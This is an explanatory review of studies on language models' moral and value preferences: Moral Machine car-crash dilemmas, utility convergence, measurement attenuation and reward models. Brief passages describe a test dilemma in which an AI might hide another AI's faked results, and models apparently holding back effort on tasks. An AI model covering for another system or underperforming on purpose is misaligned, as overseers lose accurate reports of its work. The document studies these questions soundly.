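Researchers have given much the same test of one kind of moral judgment to people around the world and to dozens of language models. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked people whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Researchers can use the answers to check whether models agree most on the preferences that people in different cultures share.

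### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a game-like website that showed visitors two outcomes of an unavoidable car accident. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other, it swerved and killed another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. People from 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions.

The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car swerved, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

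Because the site combined these attributes at random, young groups were as likely as elderly ones to be crossing legally. Awad and colleagues could therefore isolate the effect of age by averaging over everything else. They called the result the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, it is

AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

This came to 0.49. In a choice between a young group and an elderly one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so they must be about 0.745 for the young and 0.255 for the elderly. An effect of 0 would mean age made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean everyone always spared the young.

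An effect of 0.49 can hide disagreement, just as an average beauty rating can. It could mean that everyone spares the young about three times in four, or that three quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the elderly.

### Which preferences people share

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made some preferences stronger or weaker but reversed none.

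To compare cultures, the researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their effects were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French influence.

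The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. People in individualistic countries cared more about saving the larger number. The three strongest preferences are therefore widely shared in direction but vary in strength. Only the preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

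The clusters show where countries differ but not by how much, because the researchers first rescaled all nine effects to vary equally. Unlike the ranking study of smells, the experiment also does not show how much of the variation is between countries and how much is between individuals. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. As in the first experiment, the overall pattern was the same everywhere, but the strength of the preferences varied considerably by country.

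The main weakness of the Moral Machine data is that visitors chose to take part. The researchers describe their sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public interested in driverless cars. Such people may be more alike across countries than the general population is, which would make preferences look more universal than they are. National samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, and most respondents came from the West. Even in this sample, the more a country's values differed from those of the United States in a separate survey, the more its Moral Machine answers differed from American ones (correlation 0.49).

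### How far models are from people

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, an early test, Takemoto (2023) gave up to 50,000 of the dilemmas as text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the smallest version of Llama 2. Most of these models preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. But some of their preferences were much stronger than people's, a pattern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls exaggerated and almost deterministic.

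Takemoto summed up the comparison by treating the nine effects as coordinates. If a model's effects are mᵢ and people's are hᵢ, the distance between them is

D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

The two GPT models were closest to people and PaLM 2 was furthest away. Larger studies followed. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) covered 52 models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covered 75 model configurations, which ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts).

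Larger models were closer to people, but the distance shrank slowly, in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the model's size. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, although nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025. The trend with size may be specific to these dilemmas. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used other moral questions and found that more capable models were further from a sample of Americans, though it had few questions and few answers from each model.

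A model can be close to the human average without agreeing well with people. A model that always spared the young would have an effect of 1 for age, which is 0.51 away from people's 0.49. A model that ignored age would have an effect of 0, which is slightly closer, at 0.49 away. The measure compares one model with an average over many people, and that average is moderate partly because people disagree. In *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025), researchers added randomness to models' internal processing, which made the models less confident and brought their answers closer to people's. This may move a model towards the average without making its answers more like any individual's.

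*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) tested a dozen models in ten languages. Three of the models answered more or less at random, yet their effects typically differed from people's by only 0.32 to 0.34 per attribute, compared with 0.30 for the best model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. Over nine attributes, a difference of 0.33 gives a distance of √9 × 0.33, or about 1.0, which is a useful baseline for random answers. Takemoto's simplest fitted line gives a distance of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 1,000 billion. On this estimate, the largest models were somewhat closer to people than random answers would be, and the smallest were further away.

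Takemoto also found that larger models varied less in their distance from people, and suggested that these models might be converging on one moral profile. But, as with predictions of beauty, two models can be equally close to people without being close to each other.

### One model with opposite preferences

The wording of the question can even reverse a model's apparent preferences. When Vida and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, it spared pets over humans, smaller groups over larger ones, and people of low status over those of high status. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the same model spared humans in 93.8% of cases, the larger group in 83.2% and people of higher status in 70.9%.

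Llama may have misunderstood Vida and colleagues' test, which could explain the conflict. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about which group the car "should save". Vida and colleagues described two scenarios in which different characters died, and told the model to choose one by number. If Llama gave the number of the group it wanted to save, all its preferences would be recorded in reverse. Every strong preference it showed in that test was the reverse of people's. But this doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Llama showed little preference about age in Vida and colleagues' test but spared the young in 77.3% of cases in Jin and colleagues' test.

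PaLM 2 may have made a similar mistake. When it chose to save the smaller group, its stated reason was often that fewer people would die.

Minor changes to how a dilemma was presented mattered less. Jin and colleagues put each dilemma to two Llama models in five paraphrases, and in 75.9% of cases at least four of the five answers matched, compared with 37.5% expected from random choices. When the order of the two groups was swapped, 18 of 19 models gave the same answer at least 94% of the time, so position bias was a much smaller problem here than in the comparisons of designs.

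### Whether models agree most where people do

None of these studies reports whether models agree more on the preferences that people share than on those that vary by culture, but some of their published figures are relevant. Jin and colleagues list how often each of seven Llama models spared the favoured group, averaged over many languages. The last column of the table below gives the standard deviation of the seven percentages, so a lower number means closer agreement.

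| Group spared | Preference among people | Seven Llama models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Strong, but weaker in the Southern cluster | 76.5–96.1% | 6.4 |
| More lives | Strong, especially in individualistic countries | 73.7–83.2% | 3.0 |
| The young | Strong, but weaker in the Eastern cluster | 47.7–77.3% | 11.4 |
| Higher status | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern | 63.7–72.2% | 3.2 |
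| Women | Stronger in the Southern cluster | 72.2–91.4% | 5.8 |
| The fit | Stronger in the Southern cluster | 66.3–76.5% | 3.3 |

The first three rows cover the preferences people agree on most, but they don't have the lowest standard deviations among the models. The models agreed about status and fitness almost as closely as about the number of lives, and they disagreed most about age, one of people's three strongest preferences. Much of the disagreement about age came from the small models. Among the three models with 70 billion parameters, the gap between the highest and lowest percentage averaged about 7 points for the first three rows and about the same for the last three.

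Seven models from one company are a poor sample, but the four models in Takemoto's first test don't show the expected pattern either. Three of the four favoured humans over pets, and three favoured the larger group. But three also favoured women, three favoured pedestrians, and three mildly favoured unfit people over fit ones, the opposite of what people prefer.

Jin and colleagues' full set of 19 models offers a little support for the idea. The models' preferences about gender, age and fitness correlated most strongly with their overall distance from people (0.68 to 0.87), while those about species, number and status correlated less strongly (0.30 to 0.45). An attribute on which models differ widely tends to have a high correlation, so the models may have differed less about species and number, as the idea predicts. But they may also have differed less about status, on which cultures vary.

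The answer also depends on whether one compares how often models spare a group or which verdicts they give on particular dilemmas. Suppose two models each spare humans over pets in 89% of dilemmas, the average in the table, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. They will give the same verdict in about 80% of those dilemmas (0.89² + 0.11²). If both spare people of higher status 69% of the time, they will agree in only 57% of dilemmas about status. So models would often give the same verdict where human preferences are strongest, simply because their own preferences are strong there too.

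Takemoto has published all nine effects for each of the 75 configurations, so one could test directly whether the attributes whose effects vary most between models also vary most between countries. With only nine attributes, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

### Asking in other languages

Jin and colleagues translated 460 moral dilemmas into 107 languages to test whether models answer in each language like the people who speak it, as they should if they learned moral preferences from each culture's text. All 19 models changed their preferences with the language, but not in ways that match human cultures. When the researchers grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's answers, the group where the model valued animals most included Dutch, Georgian, Tamil and Yoruba. English was in another group with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

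Some of this variation may come from mistranslation. The researchers used Google Translate, and the Polish and Amharic versions, each rated by only one bilingual person, scored little more than 2 out of 5. Vida and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Moral Machine's own translations of the dilemmas, but still no model reproduced the human clusters.

Later studies agree that asking a model in another language does not reliably make its answers reflect the values of that language's speakers. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' verdicts varied across six languages, but their reasoning varied less and was only inconsistently related to the values of each language's speakers. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most such tests can't separate the effect of the question's language from that of the language in which the model reasons. *Auditing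 LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) compared models with country-level Moral Machine data and found that they largely failed to distinguish between cultures. Only examples that contrasted one culture with another helped more reliably.

A model can also make cultures look more alike than they are. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini questions from two international values surveys in the languages of each country. The differences between Western and other countries were smaller in the model's answers than in people's, but the differences within each group were not. Its answers about acts such as bribery and tax cheating were almost equally disapproving in every language, but its answers about political violence varied more between countries than people's did. The study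 tested only one older model, so it doesn't show whether models from different companies would distort the differences in the same way.

### Forced choices and refusals

The Moral Machine didn't let people answer that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format creates the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. When they revised the test, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat human lives equally. The objection applies to the preferences for the young, women, the fit and people of high status, so the preference for the young may be nearly universal only among people who have to choose. It applies less to the preference for humans over pets, which doesn't rank one human life above another.

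Models sometimes refuse to choose an option in a dilemma. Vida and colleagues excluded every version of Llama 2 because it declined all their dilemmas. Jin and colleagues found that newer models refused more often than GPT-3, and that models answered dilemmas about species and the number of lives but avoided those about gender. Researchers usually discard refusals, so their figures for gender come only from the dilemmas a model answered. This makes comparisons between models least reliable for some of the preferences that vary most between cultures.

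Jin and colleagues also altered four open models to refuse less, and found that the models' answers moved closer to people's. But the people had no way to refuse. If Bigman and Gray are right, a model that declines to choose between a man and a woman may be closer to what most people want than one that picks the woman.

### Familiar dilemmas

Models may also have been trained on text about the Moral Machine experiment, which attracted worldwide attention and whose main findings fit into one sentence. A model trained on the finding that people prefer to spare the young can apply it to any combination of characters, including ones it hasn't seen. Takemoto argues that memory can't explain the results, because the test combines attributes in so many ways that a model is unlikely to have seen the same dilemmas before. This doesn't rule out memory of the findings.

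Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 everyday moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority of people, but gave different weight than people did to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. They could therefore still disagree with people about unfamiliar cases.

New cases would therefore make a better test. Jin and colleagues suggest dilemmas about organ transplants and firefighters, and researchers could add attributes that no published survey has covered. If they tested the models before publishing the human answers, no match could come from training on those answers.

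## Language models choosing between states of the world

Driverless-car dilemmas cover only a few moral preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between a much wider range of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They reported that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, and called this utility convergence.

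### From choices to utilities

The study used 500 short descriptions of events and 23 models, 18 of them open and 5 proprietary. Each question described two events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and a gift of $500,000, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred.

Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders to allow for position bias. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, whichever came first. The researchers concluded that models stick to one letter when they are indifferent. Averaging over the two orders counts these answers as a 50–50 choice.

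To turn the choices into utilities, which are numbers for how much each event is worth to the model, they used a Thurstonian model. It assumes that the utility of an event x varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and that the chooser picks whichever event has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

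P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit all the choices, and the means serve as the model's utilities. Adding the same number to every mean would change no prediction, so only the differences between utilities matter.

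A utility function can describe a model's choices well only if those choices are fairly consistent. One test is how often a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events. The rate of cycles fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately for more capable models.

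### Utility convergence

Mazeika and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of models' utilities for the same events, which equals the Pearson correlation if each model's utilities average zero. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had more similar utilities. They also grouped each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score, and found that the standard deviation of the utilities within these groups fell as scores rose.

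Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' evaluations may converge for the same reason as their descriptions of the world, which is pretraining on overlapping data. They can't test this well with their data, because the models they list had all been adapted for chat, and similar tuning could have produced the same trend. Comparing base models would help separate the two explanations, since some differences between reward models come from their base models.

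The study didn't give people the same choices, so it can't show whether models agree more than people do. Its closest substitute for a human comparison is a set of politicians simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. The model's utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. On 150 proposals for US policy, most of the models without an assigned persona clustered together politically.

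### How consistency can look like convergence

Neither measure of similarity can tell growing agreement from growing consistency. A noisy model's utilities contain random errors, and these errors hide some of its agreement with other models. Statisticians call this attenuation. If two models' errors are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

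A model's reliability here is the correlation between its utilities from two separate runs of the test. Suppose two small models have a true correlation of 0.8, and so do two large ones. If each small model has a reliability of 0.4, their observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. If each large model has a reliability of 0.9, their observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Agreement seems to more than double with size, although the underlying preferences are equally similar in both pairs.

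The second measure has the same weakness, because random errors push utilities apart even when the preferences behind them match.

Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that reliability rises with capability, since the more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences and a utility function fitted their choices better. The paper doesn't correct for this difference in reliability. It found that utilities stayed largely the same under translation, typing errors, new wording, different option labels and added pages of software code, but it tested this only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while the models it lists go down to half a billion parameters.

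This argument casts doubt on the trend but not on the agreement among the largest models, because unrelated errors can only lower a correlation. The effect may also be smaller than in the example, because each utility combines many choices, so even a model that chooses inconsistently could have fairly reliable utilities.

Researchers could check this by testing every model twice and dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. In the example, both 0.32/0.4 and 0.72/0.9 give 0.8, and the trend disappears. The two runs should use different wording, because a model that always picked the longer description would look perfectly reliable if the descriptions never changed.

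The choice of events also affects how much agreement the study finds, as the choice of smells did for people. Almost anyone would prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. Suppose that 80% of the variance in utilities lies between broad categories, such as disasters, gifts and debts. If two models agreed completely about the categories and not at all about the events within them, their utilities would still have a correlation of 0.8.

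### Better and worse versions of the same event

Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took events from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property, such as the depth of a recession. Each event and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after they removed the doubtful ones.

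Models then chose between each step and 30 events from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. As the steps improve, a coherent model should choose the ladder's event at least as often as before. On average across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean only about 8% of single steps went the wrong way (0.917⁶ ≈ 0.595). In 77.2% of sequences, a statistically significant trend followed the order of the steps. Ajayi and colleagues accept that the models respond to the quality of an event, but argue that their choices don't form one consistent ranking.

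The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always chose the ladder's event, however bad the version, would never show a dip and would always pass. This may have raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate. With reasoning switched on, it had the highest pass rate (80.1%) but the smallest share of significant trends (58%), and its choices hardly changed from step to step.

Size did not reliably improve coherence. The table shows the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

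| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three, but it lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues take the lack of a trend with size as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence emerges with scale. However, companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. If consistency has stopped rising with size in recent models, attenuation can't explain any further convergence among them. It could still explain the earlier trend, which included much weaker models.

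Another problem is that a model may not have a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested seven open models on city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and driverless-car dilemmas. Even after allowing for the effects of wording, order and labels, the paper found cycles in the models' choices that no single utility function, however noisy, could explain.

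A mixture of rankings can produce such cycles. Suppose that each time a language model chooses, it follows one of three rankings at random: ABC, BCA or CAB. It will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. The Thurstonian model can't reproduce this pattern, because A's mean would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

Mixtures also complicate comparisons between models. The same paper found that two models can agree on average while the separate rankings behind their choices disagree, and that the reverse can happen too. Similar lists of utilities may therefore hide different preferences, as similar average beauty ratings can.

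### The effect of the task and the length of the answer

People rarely ask a chatbot which state of the world it prefers. They ask it to write something, and it makes choices as it writes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when it chooses as part of a writing task. Five models chose between 50 events, either with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

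A model's broad ranking of events hardly changed between contexts, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of the events changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, with the largest shifts for animals and human lives. The high correlation mostly reflects agreement about broad categories, such as ranking saved lives above money and money above debt. The correlations between different models could be high for the same reason.

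Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed the most sensitive to context, with significant changes in 33% of comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B the least, with 12%. This difference may also come from how consistently each model answers, because a small shift is easier to detect in a more consistent model. The average size of the shifts was almost the same, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama.

Context had a larger effect on the rates at which models trade one thing for another. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such rates by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, and the utility of saving one life is higher by d in the first, then one life there is worth e^(d/a) lives in the second. Modest changes in utility can therefore cause large changes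 in the exchange rate, which is 2.7 to 1 when d equals a and 10 to 1 when d is 2.3 times a.

Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler rate, the ratio of two events' utilities when "no change" counts as zero. For the median pair of events, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some rankings that matter for safety also changed with context. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

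All five models responded to context in partly the same way. In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on qualities such as beauty and culture. Every model ranked poorer countries relatively higher when writing a video script and relatively lower when given no context. Two models tested in the same context may therefore look more alike than they would across the range of tasks people give them.

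The length of an answer also matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested five small models, each before and after its developer tuned it. The models first gave short verdicts on everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose an illness. They then wrote long answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they held most strongly. Nair and Wang inferred the importance of 301 values from the verdicts and, separately, from the order of the arguments.

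The two sets of priorities were only weakly correlated. Answers with 5 arguments also gave different priorities from answers with 10 or 20, which matched each other better. Tuning made the models somewhat more consistent, mainly between short and long answers.

Noise probably explains some of the mismatch, since many of the 301 values can't have come up often. Nair and Wang suggest this for one model, OLMo, whose long answers to the same question disagreed with each other. Short and long answers also measure different things, because a short verdict shows which values the model favors when they conflict, while the order in which an essay raises values may depend on what makes a good opening.

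### Priorities that models share

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from named values instead of events. It introduced LitmusValues, which infers a model's priorities among 16 values from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face. In one, an AI must decide whether to hide another AI's faked results to protect promising medical trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values behind each option, and each choice counted as a win for the chosen option's values over the other's. LitmusValues turns these wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

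All the leading models ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They disagreed widely about care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 put it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, an AI that was supposed to grade only the technique of a student's essay noticed a hidden plea for help about problems at home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report it, and the other two did not.

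Privacy may rank high partly because of the test's design. Privacy violation is one of seven kinds of risky behaviour that the dilemmas cover, so the safer option may often have been the one that protected privacy. Ranks also don't show how far apart the ratings are, so a value in third place could have nearly the same rating as one in tenth.

In most families, large and small models had similar priorities, though Llama 4 and Gemma 3 were among the exceptions. This is hard to reconcile with utility convergence, because if neither Llama's priorities nor Claude's change with size, the large Llama and Claude models can't be closer to each other than the small ones are. But LitmusValues leaves out the very small models at one end of Mazeika and colleagues' trend.

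Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. They collected 520 responses to questions that people had asked chatbots, advice columns and Reddit. People rated how closely each response matched their own thoughts and also took a standard values questionnaire. If people who valued tradition tended to identify with a response, for example, it became a test item for tradition. Then 44 models rated the same responses.

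Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction (thinking and acting independently), and low on power, achievement and tradition. Han and colleagues think this pattern probably comes from tuning. Larger models had bigger gaps between their highest and lowest scores, while small models' scores were nearly the same across all values.

Large models' more pronounced profiles could make them look more alike, through attenuation, and don't mean that they differ more from each other. Suppose that noise adds a variance of 0.15 to each model's scores. If a small model's true scores have a variance of 0.1 across the ten values, the reliability of its profile is 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. If a large model's have a variance of 1.35, the reliability is 1.35/1.5, or 0.9. These are the reliabilities that turned a fixed correlation of 0.8 into 0.32 and 0.72.

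In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. They measured both on the same ten values and reported that advanced models form a tight cluster outside the human range. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

The paper's figures don't fully support a tight cluster. Doubao 1.5 was 0.536 from the average human profile and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from it, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart, compared with an average distance of 0.527 between human profiles. The six OpenAI models in the same table were all at similar distances from the average human profile (0.95 to 1.14), so some of the clustering may reflect how many models came from one company.

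Zhang and colleagues also followed the GPT, Qwen and Llama families over successive releases. Each model's answers became less scattered from one generation to the next, but the average profile kept changing, so the models were not settling on one set of values. Less scatter means that a model agrees more with itself, and this added reliability could make different models seem to converge. The trend may not hold for recent models, since the paper's figure for the spread of a model's answers rises from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5.

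The three studies only partly agree on what models value.

| Study | What models did | Common high priorities | Common low priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Chose actions in dilemmas for AI systems | Privacy | Creativity, adaptability, learning |
| Han and colleagues | Rated responses to real questions | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Power, achievement, tradition |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered survey questions in varied situations | Stimulation, self-direction | Not listed |

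Stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement, was among the top three values for 11 of the 12 proprietary models that Zhang and colleagues list, but it was close to neutral in Value Portrait. Only one of the 12 had benevolence in its top three. The two studies agree more on self-direction, which was in the top three for seven models, and on power and tradition, which were in the top three for none.

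Most models scored high on benevolence but differed widely on care, although the two values are closely related. The form of the question may explain this. A model can identify with a kind response without giving anything up, whereas LitmusValues makes it choose between care and something else, such as following instructions. The evidence therefore suggests that models generally agree in approving of kindness, independence and privacy and in placing little value on power and tradition, but that they differ more in what they will give up when two good things conflict.

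### Whether the choices predict behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models increasingly act on their utilities. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility. For the largest models, the two matched more than 60% of the time. But the models were only answering hypothetical questions.

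Models' general statements about their values are a poor guide even to their other answers. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, and the resulting rankings had correlations of −0.12 and −0.32 with those from the dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in their choices. The choices were also more consistent across contexts than the direct answers, and Chiu and colleagues report that these choices help predict risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate safety test.

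The preferences models show in simple choices don't carry over well to games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off choices than in strategic games with another player.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. Three other models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

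Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since their work won 76.8% of comparisons when they were told how important it was to perform well, and 61.2% when they were called "world-class" instead of "skilled".

Consequences may still affect a model's work. In most cases, the preferred and less preferred outcomes were both good and differed only in whose lives the sponsor would save. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work beat work done with no sponsor in only 40.5% of comparisons. The models may have been holding back, perhaps because their developers had trained them to avoid helping such causes.

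Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. So a model's choices between events seem to predict its advice and refusals better than its effort on tasks. Two models with similar utilities may well give similar advice, but that similarity is weak evidence that they would pursue the same goals.

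## Reward models trained on the same human preferences

Developers usually tune an assistant with human feedback before they release it. Many use a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. If models get their values from this feedback, reward models trained on the same feedback should have the same values. Researchers can test this fairly cleanly by keeping the feedback fixed and changing only the language model they start from.

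### How a reward model learns from choices

A language model's last layer turns its representation of a text into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes how developers make a reward model by replacing that layer with one that produces a single number, the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually comes from the representation of the final token, which the network computes after processing the whole prompt and answer.

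The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person chose. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two rewards into the probability of that choice:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the reward. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

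Loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the chosen answer has a reward of 3 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the predicted probability is σ(2), or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the rewards were swapped, the loss would be 2.13. The formula resembles the Thurstonian model of choices between events, but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probability or the loss (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*). Researchers therefore compare how reward models rank answers, not the rewards themselves.

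### The same feedback, different starting points

When two assistants from different companies disagree, the cause could be their training text, example answers, human raters or tuning methods. One team can train reward models from two base models using the same preference pairs, code and settings, so any difference between the results must come from the base models or from chance. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether training on the same feedback produces shared values.

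Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of T5, an older language model, from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, using the same human choices between pairs of texts. On new pairs of the same kind, all 25 were about equally accurate. At the largest model size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for summaries and 69.2% for helpful answers, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

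When two reward models built from different copies of T5 each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Random picks would have differed 94% of the time, so the models' standards did overlap. Reward models built from the same copy agreed more. Base models that differ only by chance can therefore affect a reward model's choices, and commercial base models differ in far more ways.

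### Ranking every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues examined which answers reward models score highest. Using ten openly available models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark, they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

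Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest rewards to versions of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest rewards mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code.

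All ten models' rankings were positively correlated, but the strength of the correlation varied. Considered alone, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar two models were. When the researchers also considered size, developer and position on RewardBench, position explained nearly everything. The base model could still have played a larger role, because it overlapped with position on RewardBench. The three highest-ranked models there were all large Gemma models, the next six were all built on Llama, and the last was a small Gemma model.

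Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people, using the website EloEverything, where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia, such as bike lanes and sliced bread. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Kendall's tau averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users' ranking. This means that two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the users agreed on about 65%.

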